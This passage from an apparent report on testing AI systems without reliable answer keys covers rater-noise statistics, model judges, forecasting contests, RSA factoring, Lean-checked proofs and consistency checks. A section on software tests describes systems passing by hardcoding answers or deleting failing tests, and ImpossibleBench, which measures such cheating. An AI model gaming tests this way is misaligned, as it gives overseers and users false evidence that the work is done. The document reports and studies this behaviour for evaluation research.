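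lexEN has no control sample, which Philippov and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Instead, they counted how many of the 4,554 unreviewed answers five other families of models disputed. All five disputed 16, and at least four disputed about 50. This suggests that few obvious mistakes remain, but it can't reveal mistakes that those models also make. The random checks of BIRD and of the photographs can, as long as the experts recognise the mistakes when they see them.

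### Estimating accuracy without a correct key

Statisticians have methods for estimating accuracy when every source of answers is fallible. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979. It needs several people to label the same items and works as follows:

1. Treat the majority's answer to each item as true.
2. Estimate how often each person gives each answer when a particular answer is true.
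3. Use those rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for every item, which gives more weight to the people who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

The method can overrule a majority. Suppose yes and no are equally common. One annotator, who is right 95% of the time, answers yes, and two others, who are each right 70% of the time, answer no. The odds in favour of yes are (0.95/0.05) ÷ (0.70/0.30)², or about 3.5 to 1, so the single annotator is probably right.

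Hui and Walter's 1980 method needs only two sources, such as a doctor and a program, but also two groups of patients with different rates of disease. Each group's patients fall into four categories: positive according to both sources, negative according to both, positive according to the doctor alone, and positive according to the program alone. The four shares must add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent figures, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: the doctor's sensitivity and specificity, the program's sensitivity and specificity, and the rate of disease in each group. A tester can therefore solve for all six, assuming that both sources do better than chance and are equally accurate in both groups. In principle, this could show that the program is better than the doctor without anyone knowing which patients were ill.

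Both methods assume that the sources make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. If the doctor and the program tend to miss the same tumours and raise the same false alarms, Hui and Walter's method has two more unknowns, the overlap in errors among ill patients and the overlap among healthy ones. That makes eight unknowns, which six figures can't determine. A third group of patients doesn't help, because its results are another mixture of the same two patterns, one for ill patients and one for healthy ones.

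When labelers make the same mistakes, Dawid and Skene's method produces confident wrong answers. Suppose many doctors read the same X-rays and each is right on 90% of them. They all make the same mistake on 5% of the X-rays, and their other mistakes are independent. The method treats the shared mistakes as correct, so it estimates each doctor's accuracy at 95%. Its estimate for a perfect program is also 95%, because the program's answers differ from the accepted ones on exactly those X-rays.

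Chew and colleagues mention a later version of the method, GLAD, that also estimates how difficult each item is. This helps if difficult items make people guess, but not if an item misleads most people in the same way, because GLAD assumes that annotators of ordinary skill do no worse than guessing on even the hardest item.

### Removing rater noise from ratings

For ratings on a scale, Loukina and colleagues (2020) recommend a measure called PRMSE, short for proportional reduction in mean squared error. It estimates how well a system predicts the true rating, meaning the average that a very large number of raters would give. Some of the work must have ratings from two people. Half the average squared difference between their ratings estimates V, the variance of one rater's random error. The tester then subtracts V from the system's average squared error against the human ratings, and also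 from the variance of those ratings:

PRMSE = 1 − (system's squared error − V)/(variance of human ratings − V)

Suppose examiners' marks have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.64, so V is 0.36. A system with a squared error of 0.50 against those marks seems to explain only half of their variation, but its PRMSE is 1 − 0.14/0.64, or about 0.78. A perfect system has a squared error of 0.36, all of it from the examiners' noise, and a PRMSE of 1. The correction therefore removes the cap that random noise imposes. One examiner's raw marks would have a PRMSE of about 0.44, so the system is much better than a single examiner on this measure.

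The subtraction is valid only if the raters' errors are unrelated to one another and to the system's. The examiners who favour long essays, for example, differ from one another only in their noise, so V is still 0.36 and their shared preference for length counts as part of the true rating. Quality accounts for only half of the variation in their marks, so a perfect judge of quality has a squared error of 0.50 and a PRMSE of 0.78, while a system that rewards length exactly as the examiners do has a PRMSE of 1. A tester who sees 0.78 can't tell whether the system misjudged fairly marked essays or judged perfectly and scored lower because of the examiners' bias.

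### A model as judge and a few trusted labels

Because experts are expensive, testers would also like a language model to do most of the grading. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes calculating a system's accuracy using the rates at which the judge correctly and mistakenly approves answers. Estimating these rates normally requires some trusted labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how many trusted labels a judge can save.

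In one method, a model acts as judge and grades many of the system's answers, while experts grade a small random sample of the same answers. The tester calculates the average difference between the judge's grades and the experts' grades on that sample, then corrects the judge's overall average by that amount. The result is right on average even if the judge is bad, but the small sample makes it uncertain. A better judge reduces the uncertainty, so the tester needs fewer expert labels.

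Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge can reduce the number of expert labels by a factor of at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's answers are. The factor is then at most two. If a tester would need 1,000 expert labels without the judge, at least 500 are still necessary with it, however many answers the judge grades.

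The saving is often smaller. If the judge and the system are both right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, ρ² is about 0.39, and the tester still needs about 610 of the 1,000 labels. In experiments with two well-known language model tests, the saving was more than half only when leading models graded much weaker ones.

The theorem applies to right-or-wrong verdicts, items sampled at random and methods that are correct on average. When the judge gives a probability instead, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the standard method only. A judge can replace more of the expert labels if judging an answer is much easier than producing it. For instance, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of four. The same limits apply to people, so online workers who are less accurate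 than the system can replace at most half of the expert labels.

Leaving out the expert labels altogether can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One system gets five of those 10 wrong, another gets two wrong, and neither makes other mistakes. Their true accuracies are 95% and 98%, but they score 95% and 92% against the judge's answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if the systems correctly answer every question that the judge gets right.

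### What experts cannot recognise

How much a repair raises the cap depends on the kind of mistakes in the key. Rechecking disputed items raised it by about four points for lexEN, if the corrections are right, and revising BIRD's answers raised it by about ten. Dawid and Skene's method and PRMSE can remove most of the effect of random mistakes, which may be enough to show that a system beats an individual expert, but they don't correct mistakes the experts share. Using a model as judge makes grading cheaper but doesn't raise the cap, because the experts' labels still determine which answers count as right.

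Control samples and larger panels can find more of the remaining mistakes, but only if the experts can recognise the right answer when they see it. They usually can if the mistake in the key was a slip. If a system is right for a reason the experts can't follow, they will uphold the key and mark the system wrong again. The lexicographers upheld the key on 96 of the items GPT-5.5 disputed. The model was probably wrong on most of those, but the review can't show whether it was right on a few. The better the system is compared with the reviewers, the more of its correct answers they are likely to reject this way.

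The experts could not decide whether the answer key was right for 689 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Showing that a system had answered them all correctly would take some other kind of evidence.

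## When can events or mechanical checks do the grading?

If experts can't tell whether an answer is right, a tester may be able to wait for an event that settles it, such as the final result of a Go game or a later diagnosis in cancer screening. Forecasting contests do this for almost any question whose answer will be known by a set date. For other questions, the tester can run a mechanical check, which can confirm an answer even to a previously unsolved problem.

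### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster gives the probability that something will happen, and the tester waits to see whether it does. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

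Suppose the event's true chance is 70%. Different forecasts would then do as follows:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The best possible average is 0.21, and a forecaster gets it by stating the true chance. If the true chance is q and the forecast is f, then

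expected score = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The first term is due to chance, and the second measures the forecaster's error. A perfect forecaster therefore can't get a perfect score, just as a perfect system can't get full marks against a faulty human answer key. But chance worsens every forecaster's expected score by the same amount on a given question, so when two forecasters answer the same questions, the one with the smaller average squared error has the better expected score, even if both are far better than any person.

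The limit also depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose a better-informed system can divide these 70% events into two equal groups, one with a true chance of 90% and the other 50%. Its best average score is then (0.09 + 0.25)/2, or 0.17. The system's extra skill improves its score even if no human can tell the two groups apart.

A Brier score doesn't show how far a forecaster is from perfect. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives scores from October 2025 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 (lower is better). That put the superforecasters ahead by 0.02, but nobody knows how much of their 0.081 was due to chance.

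### Forecasting contests in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters were about level with the best people. The forecasting site Metaculus describes the Metaculus Cup as its most popular human tournament, which bots can enter but not win prizes in. AI systems took the top two places that summer, in results that AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won before. The contest was close, since the standings for 20 August in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had a person in second place. (De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters.)

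Rank in such a contest depends partly on how many questions an entrant answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, and also 37th among the 51 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Everyone who answered fewer questions therefore finished below it, though some of them may have been better forecasters.

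Metaculus's *FutureEval* provides a more controlled comparison. Developers' bots compete in four-month seasons, and hand-picked professionals answer some of the same questions. On the summer 2026 questions, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale, where 0 means that the two teams did equally well (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026.

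If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93.5% of the time. The result is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove the teams were equally good. The same figure implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really have been about 6 points better.

The choice of competitors also matters. In the spring, Metaculus formed the bot team from the bots that had finished in the top ten, which probably favoured those that had been lucky as well as good. When Wilson ranked bots and professionals individually for the summer, professionals took the first four places. Bots came first and second in the Cup that summer, so whether the best forecaster was human depended on the contest.

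ForecastBench also points to a tie. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. *The copier line* instead compares the forecasters with prediction market prices. On questions from these markets, where people bet on events, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price, which works as a probability. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price, and none demonstrably did better.

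A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored most of the field. Unlike a machine that copies the mistakes in an answer key, it would deserve its score, because the price was more accurate. But that accuracy would come from the people who placed the bets. To find out what a system adds to human judgment, a tester has to compare it with the price or hide the price from it.

### What it costs to wait for events

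Testers need many questions to compare forecasters because chance strongly affects each outcome. Suppose events have a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score (squared error) is better by an average of 0.01 per question. On any one question, it is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. It takes about 340 independent questions for the average lead to be twice its standard error. If the second forecaster said 65%, it would take more than 1,300.

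In FutureEval's spring season, 297 questions counted towards the bots' scores, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Related questions provide even less information than their number suggests. If ten questions depend on the result of one election, a forecaster who is wrong about the election may get all ten wrong.

The questions also have to resolve soon. Metaculus's examples from the spring include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A government might care more about whether a pension reform will leave people better off in 2060, but by then the system that made the forecast will be long out of use, and nobody will be able to see how people would have done without the reform. Testers therefore have to assume that skill at short-term questions carries over to long-term ones, and the contests can't test that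 assumption.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

It is hard to see which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051. Dividing it by each prime number in turn finds 83 on the 23rd try, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with a single multiplication. A clever solver might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), but the person checking the answer doesn't need to know this trick.

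The same check works on much larger numbers. In 1991 the security company RSA published a list of numbers, each made by multiplying two secret primes, and challenged people to find the primes. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number on the list. As Hall explains in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, confirming the result takes one division.

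*New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) gives both factors of RSA-260. A reader can check the last three digits by hand, because the factors end in 581 and 379, whose product is 220,199, and RSA-260 also ends in 199. A computer can check all 260 digits in a fraction of a second.

Finding the factors took far more work. kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises Lu's technical account, which puts the work at about 4,900 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Lu spread it over many processors and had the factors about two weeks after the main computation began. The method was already known, and Cognition's AI coding agent, Devin, helped adapt the software to graphics processors and tune it.

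Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor a larger number, RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two factors, which anyone can multiply. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software and that the run took ten days and about 30 years of processor time. That is roughly twice the processor time RSA-260 needed, but checking the answer still takes one multiplication.

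Anyone can add up the length of a route through 50 cities and confirm that it is shorter than the best route known so far. Confirming that no shorter route exists may take vastly more work. A tester can therefore easily show that a machine has beaten the human record, even when nobody can tell how close the new route is to the shortest possible one.

### What Lean's kernel checks

Many mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, so confirming them takes a proof rather than a single calculation. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable language, such as Lean, a project Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. In an introductory talk, de Moura (2025) demonstrates Lean with a definition of an odd number, a theorem, a proof and an incorrect proof.

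One example is the theorem that the sum of two odd numbers is even. An even number is defined as one that equals 2k for some whole number k, and an odd number as one that equals 2k + 1. The two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which meets the definition of "even" with k = a + b + 1.

Lean's kernel is the small program that accepts or rejects proofs. It checks that a + b + 1 is a whole number, that doubling it gives the sum, and that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms (statements accepted without proof) and theorems it has already checked. If a proof used a + b instead, the kernel would reject it, because 2(a + b) is two less than the sum.

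The kernel's result does not depend on how the proof was found. A machine could have guessed a million times or used ideas that no mathematician understands. This makes the kernel suitable for grading a system that is better than its testers.

But the kernel can't check whether the definitions and the theorem mean what people intended. If someone mistakenly defined an even number as one that equals k for some whole number k, every whole number would be even, and the kernel would accept a worthless proof that 7 is even. It would also accept a one-line proof of any theorem that someone had first declared as an axiom. People therefore have to examine a formal proof's definitions, axioms and theorem statement, even if they never read the steps in between.

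### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, the zeta function is zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is one half. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean.

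The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.) The certification answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in a Xena Project blog post, *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement is right. Answering this still takes human judgment, because the statement has to match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. For example, it would be false without the exception for negative even numbers, since the zeta function is zero at −2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*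 (KIberblick, 2026) points out that Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded the statement to suit the proof.

The second question is whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file. The third question is whether the code proves the right statement. To check this, the community made a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical.

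Finally, the proof itself must be valid, and several checkers, including Lean's own kernel, accepted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the conclusion was not added as an assumption. One independent checker finished in under 28 minutes, while a person reading one line per second without stopping would need more than six months.

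Several checkers could contain the same bug, just as several radiologists can make the same mistake. The Lean and Mathlib communities reduced this risk by using checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

KIberblick notes that nobody had yet understood the proof when the community certified the result. A reader could be confident that the hypothesis is true without learning why. A shorter version, with 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks had confirmed both versions. The shorter version may help mathematicians find the main ideas, but it doesn't make the result more certain.

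### Papers with and without checkable proofs

Most mathematical papers don't come with a formal proof, so readers have to check them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

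About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to Buzzard's post. A kernel would catch a sign error in any step the code covers. The remaining 400 or so papers need human readers, who can miss a mistake or reject a correct but unfamiliar argument. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the mistakes somebody found within a day.

Even for papers with code, somebody has to compare the formal theorem with the one in the text. Suppose a paper announces a result for all whole numbers, but the code proves it only for those above 100. The kernel will accept the code, and a reader who sees only that it compiled will wrongly believe that the announced result has been proved. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because a vetted statement already existed. A new result may need new definitions, which people have to vet before the check can establish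 the result.

The work people put into definitions and supporting theorems can be reused. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians formalized a proof of the prime number theorem in Lean. The theorem was first proved over a century ago, but later researchers can build on the definitions and smaller results that the participants added to the library.

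### Software tests can reject good work and accept bad work

Programmers usually check software by running it on a set of examples. Running the test is mechanical, but people choose the examples and the expected results, and their choices can be wrong or too narrow.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of AI coding ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real software project in which somebody reported a problem and a developer fixed it. The AI system receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. The tests that grade the AI's fix are based on the ones that accompanied the developer's.

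Suppose a system is asked to make a program warn users when a file is missing. The developer's version prints "File not found", and the test accepts only that exact message. If the system's version also names the missing file, its warning is more helpful but fails the test. The test was supposed to check whether the program warns its users, but it checks whether the system happened to choose the developer's words.

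Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed, and at least 59% had tests that rejected working solutions. Developers had already screened all 500 tasks for unfair tests, so many mechanical tests could still have such flaws after people had checked them carefully.

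If a good solution always failed those tests, a perfect system could score no more than about 84% on the whole benchmark. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembered the developer's fix could use the required wording or function name even where the report never mentioned it. It could outscore a better programmer working from the report alone, much as an imitator can outscore a perfect system when both are graded against a human answer key.

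A system can pass the tests without doing the task. Suppose a function must sort any list of numbers, and the tests try it on three lists. A program that stores the correct answers for those three lists passes, although it can't sort any other list. A system that can edit the tests could also delete the ones it fails.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this behaviour by changing tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A system can then pass only by breaking the instructions, so a high score is a sign of cheating.

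More tests, especially hidden ones, make this kind of cheating harder, but they cover only some of the cases. Factoring doesn't have this problem because two factors are correct exactly when they multiply to give the number. For software, a developer can sometimes specify exactly what a program must do and have a system like Lean check a proof that it always does so. This works well for sorting, where the requirement is easy to state, but it would be much harder for a program meant to give users a helpful warning.

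### Problems that nobody has solved

If a mechanical check exists, the people who write a test don't need to know the answers. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. Nobody found a counterexample until 1966, when Lander and Parkin used a computer to find this one:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

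Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. For almost two centuries, a tester could have set this problem without an answer key, and anyone who could multiply could have confirmed a correct answer.

*FrontierMath: Open Problems* (2026), a collection by Epoch AI, contains problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. A computer program can check proposed solutions, so grading doesn't require a human answer, which would cap a system's score. If a solution has never appeared anywhere, a system cannot have learned it from training data, and finding it goes beyond what people had published.

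How impressive it is to solve an open problem depends on how hard people had tried to solve it. An obscure problem may be unsolved because only three mathematicians worked on it for a week, so testers need to know each problem's history as well as whether it is open. Somebody may also have solved the problem in a forgotten paper, where it has a different name. Once a solution is public, later systems can learn it, so the problem is no longer a good test of them.

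Such tests also provide little information about systems that fail. Two systems that each solve none of 20 open problems may still differ greatly in ability, and one may even be better than most mathematicians. A tester could add easier problems to separate them. If those can also be checked mechanically, the scores still don't depend on human judgment, and people's results can serve as a baseline.

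*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of subjects, with 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Most of these have no simple mechanical check. AI models screen the proposed answers, and people judge those that pass. In the first results, the best system's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and people confirmed that some of those answers were correct.

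This helps with questions whose answers an expert can recognise but nobody has yet written down. But the models and experts who judge the answers can still reject reasoning they can't follow and accept mistakes they would also make.

### What a verified answer says about the system that found it

A mechanical check can certify an answer, but it doesn't show how often the system is right. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a type of problem on each independent attempt. After 3,000 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of at least one success, and the check will identify any correct answer. On a similar problem with no mechanical check, the system would produce the same mix of right and wrong answers, but the user would have no way to find a right one.

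To measure the system's performance, a tester needs to know how many problems it tried and how many attempts it had at each. OpenAI's manuscripts are fairly informative about this. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It produced a solution or some progress on 372 of them (about 9%).

Success on one problem may not carry over to a harder version of it. Cook estimates that factoring a number of the size used in ordinary RSA encryption would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers such numbers out of reach of ordinary computers.

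The check also doesn't show how much of the work people did. Alpöge described guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof therefore certifies what Alpöge and Claude could do together, but not whether Claude could have found it alone or whether another mathematician would have had the same success with Claude.

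Anyone could have confirmed the factors of RSA-260 on the first day, but this would not have shown whether AI had helped find them, because the factors would have been the same either way. People initially got the machine's role wrong. The day after Lu posted the factor, Hall wrote in *Scientific American* that Lu had seemingly not used AI, while noting conflicting reports. Lu's technical account, published six days after the factor, described the help from Devin.

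To certify a machine working alone, a tester could choose the problems in advance, give each one to the machine without further help and publish every failure. To compare the machine with people, the tester would also have to give them the same problems, with similar time and software. Long-unsolved problems don't provide this comparison, because most mathematicians never worked on them. Even a convincing result would apply only to problems whose answers can be checked mechanically, so a system that proves theorems better than any mathematician could still be worse than mathematicians at choosing which theorems are worth proving.

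## What can be tested when there is no key, outcome or mechanical check?

Testers can look for contradictions among a system's answers even when none of the methods described so far can grade those answers, as with a forecast of what a pension reform will do by 2060. A chess program's rating of a single position is almost as hard to check, because the result of a game doesn't show which ratings along the way were right.

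### Answers that cannot all be right

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr set out the general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). The tester looks for questions whose true answers must be related in a way that people can verify, even if nobody knows the answers. If the inputs x₁, x₂, … satisfy a condition P, then the true answers y₁, y₂, … must satisfy a condition Q. The tester puts the questions to the system and checks whether its answers satisfy Q.

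For example, if White and Black swap positions on a chessboard and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move must have the same prospects as before. In forecasting, the chance that A and B both happen can't exceed the chance of A, so a system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program much stronger than any person. It rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player will win). None of the changes in the table should noticeably alter the rating, once it is expressed from the same player's point of view:

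| Change | Positions tested | Rating moved by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

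Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Having the program search eight times as many continuations cut the number of failures by a factor of only three to about seven. Looking deliberately for positions where the program fails found up to nine times as many large failures as picking positions at random.

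The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail, then asked again with changed criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one. Hardly anyone would defend both decisions, even though lawyers can disagree about who deserves bail.

### How much a contradiction proves

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. It also sets a minimum on the size of the error. Suppose two ratings, a and b, should both equal some unknown true value t. Then

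|a − t| + |b − t| ≥ |a − b|

so the average error of the two ratings is at least half the difference between them. If Leela rates a position 0.6 and its mirror image 0.1, the ratings are off by at least 0.25 on average, whatever the right rating is.

A contradiction doesn't necessarily refute a claim of superhuman performance, because a superhuman system can still make mistakes. Leela, for example, contradicts itself but beats every human player. To refute the claim, a tester has to show that the contradiction implies a minimum error larger than the error people make, which sometimes requires evidence from similar questions with known answers. Suppose forecasters are usually within five percentage points of the true chance on some kind of question, and a system's forecasts change by 20 points when the question is reworded. The system's average error across the two wordings is then at least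 10 points, so it is the worse forecaster.

Consistency can't establish the claim either, because finding no contradictions shows only that a system's error is at least zero, which is true of any system. For example, a chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all the checks in the table.

### Consistency checks on forecasters

Fluri and colleagues also gave forecasting questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows what happened when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together:

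| What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts of records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

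The instruction fixed most of the contradictions it targeted but none of the others. The apparent worsening in the last row amounts to only five of 51 question sets, so it may be due to chance.

A later study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), used ten checks and measured every violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a gambler can bet against both and profit whoever wins. The study counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed on more than half of the pairs of forecasts for an event and its opposite.

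They then compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had since resolved. The most informative check used conditional forecasts, where the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A should equal the chance of both. Across the forecasters, violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, making it a much less reliable guide to accuracy. The choice of check matters partly because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional one, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

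However, more consistency checks can't exclude every bad forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that someone who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% would answer any set of questions consistently. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens.) They asked 15 models for the chances that a share's next-day return would be in various ranges. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.33%.

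Andrews and Sarkar's measure of guaranteed profit, per unit staked, also equals the smallest possible value of the largest error in the set of forecasts. It averaged 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so on a typical day at least one of the model's 14 forecasts for a share was about 20 percentage points or more from the true chance. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, this minimum was only 0.2 points. The more consistent models were usually more accurate too, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

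That correlation may not hold if developers train systems to pass the checks. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced its contradictions, although the training didn't target them. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent in other ways.

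Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both consistency and accuracy in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They trained a small model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts together. This cut contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. One comparison method, a language model without this training, removed every contradiction they measured but made the score 4% worse, so a tester who looked only at consistency would have picked the less accurate forecasts.

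Simple checks may also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong systems. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it evaluated did extremely well on two such checks. But Andrews and Sarkar found that questions with richer logical connections produced more contradictions, and that irrelevant details in a prompt could increase contradictions tenfold.

### Telling the judge what to look for

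Consistency checks don't work well for translation, because a bad translator can make the same mistake every time. A tester can instead write down in advance how a particular sentence is likely to be mistranslated. The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs across 109 languages, and each input has at least one rule describing a specific failure.

One of the sentences to translate into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, "sestra", refers to a woman, but these nurses must be men because they hold a men's record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word. Under the rule, the judge must reject "sestra" and similar words.

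A judge who would have made the same mistake can apply this rule, because the person who wrote it has done the hard part. A translator has to notice that "men's" reveals the nurses' sex and find a suitable Czech word, while the judge has to do little more than look for the wrong word. When Zouhar and colleagues showed the rules to the translating models, the average share of translations that passed rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. When the models wrote their own rules first, the average reached only 12.9%. The models could generally avoid a mistake once somebody had pointed it out, but they couldn't anticipate it.

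The rules also changed which translator looked better. Six language models first rated the translations without rules, and all six scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations higher than the human ones. With the rules, they passed between 90% and 100% of the human translations and between 37% and 44% of Gemini's.

The human translations had an unfair advantage, since the same person wrote the translation and the rules, and the benchmark accepted an example only if that translation passed. Zouhar and colleagues therefore asked 22 other people to rate a sample. Before seeing the rules, these raters gave the human translations 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini's 77.0. After seeing the rules, they gave 90.8 and 68.1, which widened the gap from 4.4 points to 22.7. Some raters may have considered a mistake more serious because a rule mentioned it.

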